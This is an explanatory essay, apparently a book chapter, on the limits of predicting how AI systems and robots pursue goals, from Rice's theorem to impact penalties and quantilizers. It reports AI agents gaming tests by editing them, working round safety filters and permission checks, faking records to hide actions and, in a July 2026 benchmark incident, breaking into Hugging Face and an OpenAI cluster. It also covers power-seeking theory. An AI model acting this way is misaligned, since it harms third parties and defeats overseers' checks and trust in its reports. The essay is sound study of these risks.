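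The same applies to a robot's behaviour. No checker can tell, for all possible car software, whether it will ever start the engine in a closed garage. For any program *P*, someone could write car software that runs *P* with the engine off and starts the engine only if *P* stops. A checker that could tell whether the engine will start could therefore also tell whether *P* stops, and no checker can do that for every *P*.

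Rice's theorem, which Brcic and Yampolskiy describe as a generalisation of the halting result, extends that result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, meaning every property that some programs have and others do not. The theorem does not cover every question about a program. For example, running a program for 1,000 steps shows whether it stops within that limit.

Both theorems show that every checker meant to be right about all programs fails on some program, but not that any one program defeats every checker. Yampolskiy quotes the researchers Iyad Rahwan and Manuel Cebrian as writing that there are fundamental limits to verifying that code will always behave as desired "unless we execute the code". But running a program for an hour cannot show that it will never stop, and sometimes reading the code is enough to show this. For example, anyone who reads the instruction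 "repeat for ever: wait" can see that it will never stop.

Engineers can also choose which program to write. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, accepts that people can fully verify a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe from its source code. Each of the nine squares is empty or holds one of two marks, so there are at most 3⁹, or 19,683, boards to check. For larger programs, engineers can use a checker that returns "safe", "unsafe" or "don't know", and reject any program marked "don't know". This will exclude some safe programs, but neither theorem rules this out.

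They may not have to check the whole program either. Suppose the hybrid had a simple switch that let the engine start only when somebody was in the driver's seat. An engineer who had verified the switch could be sure the engine would not start in an empty car, even without knowing anything about the planner. This assumes that the seat sensor works and that nothing can bypass the switch.

Strictly speaking, the theorems do not apply to real computers, because they assume unlimited memory. A machine with *n* bits of memory and no outside input has at most 2ⁿ states, so within 2ⁿ steps it must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself for ever. With 20 bits that is about a million steps, which is easy to check, but with 1,000 bits it is about 10³⁰¹, which nobody could ever check by brute force. The difficulty for a large program is therefore its size, and the same is true of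 most robot policies. A typical neural network calculates each output in a fixed number of steps, so it is certain to stop. But even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible versions, and a robot's cameras produce far larger images in colour.

Yampolskiy responds to easy examples like tic-tac-toe by arguing that safety research, like cryptography, should concentrate on the worst case, which for him is a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. That focus is reasonable, but a result about the worst case does not carry over to a delivery robot. He also quotes Yudkowsky's warning that a claim of impossibility covers every design anyone will ever think of, so a single counterexample refutes it. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that results like Rice's rule out 100% guarantees of security. This is true of a guarantee meant to cover all software, but an individual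 program can have one, as the tic-tac-toe program shows.

### Is there a quicker way than running it?

Even if a program is certain to stop, predicting its output may take as long as running it. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility. Adding up the numbers from 1 to *n* is reducible, because the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 gives the total without adding them one by one. Wolfram's examples of irreducible computations come from cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from its own colour and those of its neighbours. For some rules, he argues, the quickest way to find the thousandth row is to work out all the rows before it.

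This would rule out shortcuts but not prediction. If the hybrid's software takes a second to plan the night's charging, a copy with the same inputs can produce the plan an hour before the car acts on it, though the copy has to do just as much calculation as the original. Irreducibility becomes a serious obstacle when the copy is no faster than the machine, or when someone wants predictions for millions of possible nights and has to run the software separately for each one.

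It may also apply only to fine detail. Yampolskiy cites the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who found that some irreducible processes are predictable at a coarser level. They built simpler automata that reproduced the originals' large-scale behaviour without the small-scale details. But no general result guarantees that a coarse question will be easier than a fine one. With the hybrid, a small difference in the battery's charge could change whether the engine runs at all, as well as when.

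### Who is unable to predict what?

The hybrid's designers cannot use any of these arguments as an excuse. Unlike Turing's challengers, they had the code. They needed to check only one car, not every possible program, and they could have run its software in a simulated garage faster than real time. Even if the car was better than they were at saving fuel, they only needed to predict whether it would run its engine indoors. They would have had to think of simulating a closed garage with the car unplugged, but no theorem prevents anyone from doing so. The owners could not have run such a test because they had no copy of the software.

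Turing and Rice proved that no single tool can judge all software correctly without ever returning "don't know", at least for programs with unlimited memory. A regulator could still require manufacturers to submit software that its tool can check.

The argument from superior skill applies most fully to people whose machine is better than they are at its whole job. They cannot predict everything it will do without help, and running a copy of it will not help if the machine acts before any copy could finish. They might still be able to prove that it will never do certain things, but only if they built it with that proof in mind.

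## What have machines done that their designers did not expect?

The hybrid is hypothetical, but real machines have often surprised their designers. Most of the famous cases come from simulations and games, where an odd method does no harm. More recently, researchers have counted how often language models complete tasks in ways their instructions forbid. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents broke into another company's computers during a test.

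### Simulations and games

In digital evolution, software makes random changes to a set of designs, keeps those that score best and repeats this for many generations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects stories from researchers in the field about results that surprised them. In one story, the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims scored simulated creatures on how fast they moved, hoping they would evolve ways of walking. Some evolved into tall, stiff towers that covered a short distance quickly by falling over. Sims had to change the simulation to prevent this.

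In another story, students wrote programs to play a version of noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. One program evolved to place its mark extremely far away. Its opponents ran out of memory storing a board big enough to include the mark and crashed, so it won. The students had not thought of this method, but it worked only because of an ordinary bug in the other programs.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recounts a case from reinforcement learning. OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game and used the game's score as the reward, expecting a high score to mean a good race. Instead, the boat circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, ran into other boats and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

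Christiano and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots using the judgements of people who watched pairs of short clips and picked the better one. One robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball instead learned to hover between the ball and the camera, where it looked to the people judging it as if it was holding the ball.

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), at OpenAI, had teams of simulated agents play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. Hiders scored for staying out of sight, and seekers for spotting them. Over many millions of games, the hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes, the seekers learned to climb in using ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps in place before the seekers could use them. The seekers then began climbing onto a box and riding it across the floor to the shelter. The researchers had not known this was possible. It worked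 because the simulation let agents push themselves forward even when they were not standing on the floor, and the box moved with them.

A machine can choose a surprising method even when its software has no bug and its goal has no gap. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to some professional commentators, and AlphaGo had calculated that a human would play it about one time in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game, and professionals came to admire the move. The rules of Go define winning completely, so AlphaGo could not have won in a way its designers would have objected to.

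Cully and colleagues (2015) deliberately collected unplanned methods so that a six-legged robot could keep walking after it was damaged. They described each gait by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, and had software search in simulation for the fastest gait of each type. It found about 13,000, including one in which no foot ever touched the ground because the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. When the researchers damaged a leg of the real robot, it tried a few of these gaits and took under two minutes to find one that worked, without anyone having to predict which it would be.

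These stories don't show how often machines surprise their designers, because people retell the surprising cases and probably don't write about many of the agents that behave as expected. Newer collections have the same problem. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by an organisation that tests AI models, lists 44 cases of AI agents acting clearly against what their users intended. Eighteen come from METR's own tests, where staff picked the ones they found most interesting from more than 100 cheating solutions. Another 24 come from public documents, 21 of them from one developer, Anthropic. That could be because Anthropic's models misbehave more than others or because Anthropic publishes more about misbehaviour.

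### How often do language models game their tasks?

When a machine meets the goal as written but doesn't do what the person wanted, as the boat did, researchers call it specification gaming or reward hacking. To measure how often this happens, they need a way to tell these cases from real successes.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, took standard programming tasks, each with a written description and a set of automatic tests, and altered the tests to contradict the description, so that no program could satisfy both. For example, if the description said a function should return 2, a test might require 3. In the main experiments, they told the models to follow the description and to stop if they found a faulty test. Any model that passed the tests must therefore have broken its instructions.

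The researchers used 103 short tasks and 349 longer ones, which involved fixing faults in real software projects. They made two versions of each task, neither of which could be passed without cheating. In the first, one expected answer was wrong. In the second, the tests required two different answers to the same question. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the longer tasks (about 265) in the first version and 54% in the second. It passed only 3 of the 103 short tasks in the first version. These figures don't estimate how often GPT-5 cheats in ordinary work, where most tasks are possible. They may also understate how often it tried to cheat, because attempts that failed the tests did not count.

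Zhong and colleagues sorted the methods into four kinds. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a test and returned the expected answer, that gave different answers each time it ran, or that changed what counted as equal. One test required the same value to equal two different pieces of text, and GPT-5 wrapped the value in an object that counted as equal to any text.

When the tests contradicted themselves, Claude models (made by Anthropic) and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of the cases where they passed. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four kinds of cheating more than 14% of the time. So for someone who knew that a model was going to cheat, a Claude model's method would have been easier to guess than GPT-5's.

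The wording of the instructions made a large difference. On the short tasks, the researchers tried four versions, all of which told the models not to modify the tests. The loosest version also told them to pass all the tests, which no honest program could do. But GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time when the researchers removed that demand. The strictest version told the models to stop and explain if a test was wrong. It reduced GPT-5's cheating rate to 1%, but had much less effect on the longer tasks.

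*Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings about its model Claude Mythos Preview, gives cheating rates on other impossible tasks, with and without an instruction not to cheat. The table shows these rates next to those from the version of ImpossibleBench in which the tests contradict themselves.

| Model | Impossible tasks | Cheating with a looser instruction or none | Cheating with a stricter instruction |
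|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Short programming tasks (Zhong and colleagues) | 92% | 1% |
| o3 | Short programming tasks (Zhong and colleagues) | over 85% | 33% |
| GPT-5 | Longer programming tasks (Zhong and colleagues) | 66% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Longer programming tasks (Zhong and colleagues) | 55% | 50% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Programming (*Reward Hacking*) | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Programming (*Reward Hacking*) | 45.0% | 37.5% |
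| Claude Mythos Preview | Operating a computer's screen interface (*Reward Hacking*) | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer's screen interface (*Reward Hacking*) | 24.0% | 31.6% |

In the last row, the model cheated more often when it was told not to. A rise of that size could be due to chance if there were only a few dozen tasks. Even so, a developer could not safely assume that an instruction that works on one model and one kind of task will work on another.

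When a task is possible, someone has to judge whether an agent solved it or cheated. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of catching coding agents that cheat: tests that the agent cannot see, checks for edited test files, and a language model acting as judge. The language model worked well in clear-cut cases, and the hidden tests added very little. The researchers caught the commercial products OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code cheating explicitly.

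How evaluators count cheating can greatly change their estimate of a model's ability. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated the length of task the model could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The estimate was about 11 hours when cheating counted as failure, which is METR's usual practice. It was more than 270 hours when cheating counted as success, which is beyond what the tasks can reliably measure. Leaving out the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

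Whether a method counts as cheating also depends on why somebody set the task. Rogero reports that the software company Cursor had a model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a programming benchmark. The auditing model judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, Claude had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. This would usually be fine for a programmer at work, but it was a problem here because the benchmark exists to measure whether models can solve the tasks themselves.

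Figures from real use are lower, though they count different things. Rogero describes a study in which Transluce, a research organisation, searched real coding sessions for cases where a model lied about its success or weakened the checks on its work. Nearly 2% of the sessions in one collection contained a flagrant or highly consequential case.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, during use inside the company, Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks to finish a user's task. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of the completions that Anthropic monitored. A completion is a single model output, and one task can involve many, so the share of tasks affected was probably higher. The figure also excludes other kinds of cheating.

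Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often. Cursor found that they generally did, except for OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench found the same general pattern, except that newer versions of Claude cheated less than an older one. SpecBench, another test of coding agents, found that more capable models cheated less. Rogero is more confident that the cheating has become more sophisticated, which probably makes a model's method harder to guess.

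### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym on several of its models. Each task required an agent to use one specified flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. The instructions warned that any other approach would fail. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

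Two accounts published on August 26 describe what happened next. One is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR employees wrote with a researcher from Redwood Research. The other is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

Many of the tasks had no solution. According to METR, the benchmark's creators estimate that the specified flaw is no use in 30 to 40% of the target programs. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another were among those 198. OpenAI had accidentally run a test similar to ImpossibleBench, with agents that could keep working for days.

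On July 8, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help in a software service that many of the agents shared, and others found it. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had used the service as an improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. They soon deduced the flags without using the specified flaws. But some had got onto the internet, read the paper that describes the benchmark, and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. Much of their joint work then went into finding a way to fool the scorer.

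Agents searched the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, hoping to learn from records of other ExploitGym runs how the scorer worked. They got into its servers on July 11, and about 700 agents eventually took part in the attack. METR looked at 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack began and found that more than 90% joined in. The agents obtained a limited amount of private data and took full control of one server.

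Hugging Face had shut them out by July 13. Over the following days, agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, and OpenAI began stopping the runs on July 19. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack, and a later section covers the case.

None of this improved the agents' scores. OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the flag, so the agents could have passed days earlier by submitting the flags they had already worked out. Someone trying to predict the agents' method from the real scoring rule alone would have failed, because the agents had read the paper and drawn the wrong conclusion about how OpenAI was scoring them.

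METR and OpenAI differ somewhat on the agents' motive. METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer and were less interested in stealing answers, since many were already confident that their task was impossible. OpenAI describes attempts to look up solutions online as a main cause of the incident, but adds that concern about the scorer kept many agents attacking Hugging Face long after they had their flags. The motive could have varied between agents, or in the same agents over time.

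The agents responded to the attack in different ways. One noted in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but still weighed that against reaching a solution. Another read about the break-in on the message board, called it "clearly unethical" and refused to take part. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the same internal research model, so knowing an agent's model would not have been enough to predict its response.

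The numbers of agents and messages are fairly reliable. METR tried to trace a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that sent them, and estimates that its records cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The conclusions about the agents' motives are less certain. METR's team had six days and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. About 5% of the agents involved had also run on that model, and METR could not rule out that it gave a misleading picture. About 7% of the transcripts contained false records that agents had created while testing ways to hide their actions. OpenAI chose the dates that METR could investigate and could remove confidential information from METR's report.

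OpenAI had some warning, because in late May one of its teams noticed the messages that its agents had been leaving one another since May 12. On July 4, agents used the shared software service so heavily that it went down. The staff who handled the outage closed some security holes and wiped the messages, but the leaders responsible did not know how significant the messages were. OpenAI later found that agents had probed their test systems more and more often during a training run that contributed to the research model.

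METR had also published its report on GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, just over two weeks before the attack began. The report described cheating and concealment. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected them, because this suggested the company would notice anything worse. OpenAI says agents gained administrator access to the shared software service on the day the report was published.

### How new were the methods?

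Almost anyone in the field could have predicted that some agents would cheat on ExploitGym, but it would have been much harder to predict that hundreds of agents would break into another company to learn about a check that OpenAI was not using. NIST, the US government's standards agency, notes that researchers have long known that AI systems exploit loopholes in their tasks. Cheating by looking for the answers was also familiar. Rogero describes how Anthropic found in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had sometimes worked out which web-research benchmark it was taking and then looked for the answer key. It succeeded twice and failed 16 times.

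The broad prediction is easier to get right than a specific one, but it gives designers less to act on. Rogero reports that the developers of the Qwen models blocked certain commands that let agents reach GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the agents then tried other commands. The developers knew what kind of cheating to expect, but not what form it would take next.

Software that isn't an agent and isn't trained by reward can also learn this kind of shortcut. Rogero cites a 2018 study in which Zech and colleagues trained software to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The software learned to recognise scans from hospitals where pneumonia was more common, and did much worse on scans from unfamiliar hospitals. Statisticians had warned for decades about such misleading correlations, but developers would still have had to notice that an X-ray can reveal which hospital it came from.

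### What have physical robots done?

There is much less evidence about physical robots, especially those that run on language models or vision-language-action models, than about software. The public cases in METR's catalogue come from documents that Anthropic and OpenAI published about their language models. Most of the robot studies described so far measured how often a robot succeeded, but did not count how often it did so in a way nobody intended.

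Yin and colleagues' drawer flip is probably the clearest example of an unforeseen method on a real arm, and it came from training by reward, without a language model. When GPT-6 Astra damaged equipment in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, it was failing at the task, not finding a clever way to do it. Cowling's arm surprised people by staying still, and some of the models that Fei and colleagues tested did so by ignoring their instructions.

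The difference may be partly because most of these robots learn from recordings of people, and so tend to use familiar methods. Robots are also not yet very good at most tasks. An arm that struggles to pick up a cup has few other ways to do it, while a coding agent that cannot pass a test honestly may know many other ways to pass. Because practice is expensive, nobody is likely to run tens of thousands of real arms at once, as OpenAI could with its agents, so rare methods have fewer chances to appear.

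Robots may also be exploiting flaws in how their tasks are scored without anybody recording it. If a scorer checks only that the table is empty, an arm that sweeps the cups onto the floor counts as successful. Readers could see this in a video but not in the reported success rates.

The difference between robots and software could shrink as language models control more of what robots do. GPT-6 Astra received its scoring rule in words, much as a coding agent can read its tests. Researchers could adapt ImpossibleBench to test whether such models game physical tasks. For example, they could glue a cup to a table, ask a robot to lift it, and tell the robot to stop if the task is impossible.

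## How far can the method be predicted or narrowed?

People may be able to predict what a robot will need to reach its goal, or how often it will do something dangerous, even if they can't predict its method. Designers can also prevent it from using some methods, though this usually rules out some good ones.

### Subgoals that many goals share

A robot that delivers parcels, one that mows lawns and one that patrols a warehouse have different goals, but all three work better with a full battery, and none works when switched off. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that advanced AI systems will show certain tendencies whatever their goals, such as protecting themselves and acquiring resources, and that even harmless goals can therefore lead to harm unless designers take care. In 2012 Bostrom called this idea instrumental convergence, meaning that some intermediate aims raise the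 chance of success for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

For the hybrid, stored energy is a resource of this kind. An engineer who asked what would help the car on almost any day would soon have thought of a full battery, and could then have listed the car's three ways of charging it: the mains plug, the brakes and the engine. The engineer couldn't have told from instrumental convergence which one the car would use at night, but could have used it as a guide to what to test.

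Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of the idea into theorems. Suppose an agent must end up in one of three states, Off, A or B, and stay there. A reward function gives the states 3, 2 and 1 points in some order. Off gets the 3 points in only two of the six possible orders. In the other four, an agent that maximises its reward avoids being switched off. With 1,000 states besides Off, and a different reward for each state, Off would be best in only 1 of every 1,001 arrangements. The theorems extend this counting to more complicated settings. Roughly, if the options one choice leaves open include a relabelled copy of those another leaves open, plus further options, the first choice is better for most arrangements of the rewards.

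Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, the average of the best scores an agent could get from there under many different reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the Off state has a power of 1/2, since the agent can only get Off's reward. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers. In the video game Pac-Man, it is best under most reward functions not to run straight into a ghost, even though most of these functions are nothing like the game's real score.

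The same reasoning implies that most reward functions would make a robot avoid breaking a vase straight away, because a broken vase leaves it with fewer options. But the robot that lost a point for every second it took to cross a room did break the vase. Its reward function was an exception that an engineer could easily write. Turner and colleagues count every arrangement of the rewards equally, but acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good one. Their theorems also assume an agent that acts optimally in a finite setting, although a later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies.

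Critics point out that something can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, says that money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals. Thorstad still would not rob a bank, even with no risk of being caught, because other people and the rule of law also matter to Thorstad. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources would delay the milk, so the agent has no reason to do it.

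Gallow then assumes that an agent's desires are picked at random and works out which choices they would favour. Only three tendencies result: leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires and having more choices later. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute the second in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that pursuing one's goals rationally does not require preserving them.

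Thorstad also shows that the theorems depend on how the world is divided into states. Suppose the designers replace Off with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent can only count sheep in different ways. If the network is big enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. A sensible agent would presumably see little difference between this and being switched off, so the number of states is a poor guide to what it would do.

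Thorstad also doubts that capable models would pursue a badly worded goal regardless of the harm. When OpenAI's GPT-4o was told to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, it said it would not give everyone tumours to speed up its research. But a model can recognise an objection and still weigh it against finishing the task, as one of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. As a group, those agents sought internet access, information and administrator rights, much as Omohundro's argument would suggest.

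Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in instrumental convergence but thinks it may have "limited predictive utility". We can't always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing something about its final goals. Tarsney expects the idea to predict more about agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, so it should predict less about a robot lawnmower, which has no such chance.

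### Motion that people expect

Roboticists have a more exact way of measuring whether a method is predictable. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, call a motion predictable if it is what an observer who knows the goal would expect. They assume that the observer expects the robot to act efficiently, so a motion's probability falls exponentially with its cost:

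P(path | goal) = e^(−cost of path) / (sum of e^(−cost) over all possible paths)

Suppose a robot can cross a room directly in 8 seconds or by a detour in 12, and both the robot and an observer judge routes only by time. If each second counts as one unit of penalty, the observer gives the direct route a probability of e⁻⁸/(e⁻⁸ + e⁻¹²), or about 98%. If the robot takes that route, its motion is highly predictable.

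If a vase stands on the direct route and the observer thinks breaking it is as bad as losing 10 seconds, the direct route counts as 18 seconds for them and the detour still counts as 12. They then give the direct route a probability of only about 0.25%. But the robot still counts only actual seconds, so it goes straight through the vase. The formula describes what the observer expects, so it forecasts the robot's choice well only if the observer and the robot weigh the routes the same way.

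A predictable motion can also leave people unsure of the robot's goal. If two cups stand side by side, the predictable way to reach for the left one is in a straight line, but for the first half of the movement an observer may be unable to tell which cup the robot is reaching for. Swinging out to the left makes this clear sooner. Dragan and colleagues call such a motion legible, and their experiments confirmed that legibility and predictability can conflict. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) therefore limited how far a robot could depart from the expected path. People found it easier to identify the goal when the motion stayed within this limit, but motion beyond it confused them and made them less confident that they knew the goal.

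Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, tested both kinds of motion on a task that people shared with a physical robot. The results suggest that these motions improved performance and made people trust the robot more or feel more comfortable with it.

Explicable planning applies the same idea to whole tasks. The planner minimises the cost of its plan plus α times the plan's distance from the one a person would expect, so a larger α favours less surprising plans. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University had people label a robot's actions with the task each one seemed to serve, then trained a model to predict the labels. With this model, their planner could prefer plans whose actions made sense to people. The group tested the approach with human subjects and physical robots.

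In the room with the vase, suppose the unexpected route counts as a distance of 1. The direct route then has a total penalty of 8 + α and the detour has 12, so the robot takes the detour and spares the vase if α is above 4. The designer no longer needs a separate penalty for each vase, cat and wet floor, as long as the model of what people expect covers them all. This approach might also have helped with the hybrid, because owners expect a parked car to stay off even if they have never thought about carbon monoxide. But the planner would also penalise good surprises, such as flipping a drawer into its cabinet or AlphaGo's 37th move.

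### Rare failures and random ones

Sometimes a designer can name a dangerous behaviour but needs to know how often it will happen. Ordinary tests are often too small to measure this. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 uses on average, 1,000 tests have a 1% chance of catching it, but there is a 63% chance that it will happen at least once in 100,000 uses.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used small tests to forecast the highest probability that any request in a much larger set would produce a given behaviour. They measured this probability, *p*, for each request in the small test, instead of recording only whether the behaviour occurred once, because *p* is often small but not zero. They then took the ten requests with the highest probabilities and converted each *p* to −log(−log *p*). The highest converted values rose roughly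 in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests, so extending the line gives a forecast for the larger set.

The researchers tested this kind of forecasting on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

In another experiment, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of instructions of the kind developers use to make a model into, for example, a sales or medical assistant. For each set, the model chose between two actions, one of which gained power, avoided shutdown or moved important information outside the company's control. They took small samples in which the model had never preferred the bad action and forecast how often it would do so in the full set. Their forecasts were typically off by a factor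 of about 11. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of more than 12,000. A factor of 11 is a large error, but a developer could still tell a risk of one in a thousand from one in ten million.

These forecasts assume that later requests are of the same kind as the tested ones, so they do not cover a robot that moves to new surroundings. Somebody also has to name the behaviour before it can be forecast, and the hybrid's designers had not done so.

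A failure is also easier to predict if it takes the same form each time. Suppose a robot arm always puts a cup down 3 cm to the right of its target. Its average squared error is 9 cm², all of it from bias, meaning the average position is wrong. A second arm misses by 3 cm to the left half the time and 3 cm to the right the other half. Its average squared error is the same, but its average position is right, so all the error is variance. After a few trials, an observer could predict where the first arm will put the next cup, but for the second arm could predict only the size of the miss and not its direction.

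In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured what share of language models' error came from variance between attempts. They gave models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini the same questions or programming tasks, usually at least 30 times each. The share rose the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took. It was also higher in longer attempts at the same question than in shorter ones, so question difficulty doesn't fully explain the rise. Within one family of models, larger models had a smaller share of variance on easy questions but the same or a larger share on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

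Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But they chose tasks with clear right answers, where they believe the goal was not badly specified. They warn that when the goal is badly specified, bias could come to dominate as models improve. Specification gaming results from a badly specified goal and can be very consistent, as it was when GPT-5 cheated on impossible programming tasks.

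Averaging several answers reduces variance. When researchers averaged o4-mini's answers in groups of up to 32, variance was inversely proportional to group size. A robot can rarely average over repeated attempts, because it can't undo a mistake such as spilling a drink. Averaging its plans before it moves may not help either, since the average of a route to the left of a cup and a route to the right could run into the cup.

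### Limits and run-time checks

Limits on speed, force and working area rule out some of a robot's methods, which forecasts cannot do, and people can set them without knowing the robot's plan. The energy of a moving arm is ½*mv*², so slowing a 10 kg arm from 1 metre per second to half that reduces its energy from 5 joules to 1.25, whatever it is trying to do, but each movement takes twice as long. An arm that can push upwards with no more than 100 newtons cannot hit anyone very hard, but it also cannot lift a box of more than about 10 kg. A strict speed limit would probably also have prevented the drawer flip. Limits help only if they apply to the right thing, and these would not have stopped the hybrid, which did not move, push anything or leave its garage on the night it killed the family.

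A run-time check compares each action with a rule just before the machine carries it out, and blocks any action that breaks the rule. Suppose a delivery robot travels at 1.5 metres per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and slows by 3 metres per second every second when it brakes. It travels 0.15 metres before it starts braking and another 0.375 metres while it brakes, so it needs about 0.53 metres to stop. If the check makes it brake whenever somebody ahead comes within that distance, it will not run into a person who is standing still, however strange its plan is, provided that the sensors detect the person and the brakes work as expected. The rule also makes the robot move slowly through a crowded corridor, even if everyone in it was about to step aside.

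The switch described earlier, which let the hybrid's engine start only when someone was in the driver's seat, is another check of this kind. It would have saved the family, but it would also have stopped the car from charging itself when parked outdoors, even though that may be a good way to save fuel.

If a learning machine loses reward when an action is blocked, training pushes it towards actions that the check misses. Software agents, including the Qwen agents, have already got round such blocks. The software has fewer ways around a seat switch wired directly to the engine than around a rule inside its own program.

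### Penalties and quantilizers

A check needs a rule about a particular danger, whereas penalties for side effects are meant to cover dangers that the designer has not listed. The machine maximises its task reward minus λ times its impact. Impact is how much the machine has changed the world compared with doing nothing, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. One version measures impact by how much the machine's ability to pursue other goals has changed.

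Suppose a robot earns 20 points for delivering a parcel across the room with the vase, and loses one point for each second it takes and λ points for each unit of impact. Delivering the parcel has an impact of 3, and breaking the vase adds 10. The direct route takes 8 seconds and breaks the vase, so it scores 12 − 13λ. The detour takes 12 seconds and scores 8 − 3λ, while staying still scores 0. The robot takes the detour if λ is between 0.4 and about 2.7. If λ is lower, it takes the direct route and breaks the vase, and if λ is higher, it stays still.

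If somebody moves the sofa so that the detour takes 19 seconds, the detour scores 1 − 3λ, and no value of λ makes the robot take it. When λ is below about 0.92 the robot goes through the vase, and above that it does nothing. With the penalty, the designer doesn't have to think of vases, but the penalty also discourages changes that people want, so it would suit a robot poorly if its job is to cook meals or demolish walls.

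A quantilizer is a machine that limits how hard it searches for the best method. It starts from a distribution of ordinary methods, such as those people would use, and picks at random from the best fraction *q* of them, rather than taking the highest-scoring method it can find. It therefore uses any particular method at most 1/*q* times as often as people would, which is 100 times as often when *q* is 1%.

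This gives a guarantee even about methods nobody has thought of, but it may be too weak for a widely sold product. Suppose drivers would run a car's engine overnight in a closed garage one night in a million. A 1% quantilizer could then do so up to one night in 10,000. In a fleet of 100,000 cars, that could happen in 10 garages every night. A larger *q* is safer but brings the machine's performance closer to that of the people it imitates. Good surprises also become rare. By AlphaGo's estimate, a human would have played its 37th move one time in 10,000, so a 1% quantilizer would have played it at most one time in 100.

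### Approval before the outcome is known

People can also review each plan before the machine carries it out and reject a method that nobody thought to forbid, if the plan describes it in enough detail. The hybrid's owners would probably have agreed to "charge the battery by 7 a.m." but might have objected to "run the engine in the garage from 11 p.m."

Approving 500 plans a day, at a minute each, would take more than eight hours. People may also approve of something that only looks good, like the robot hand that seemed to be holding a ball, or reject something good that they don't understand.

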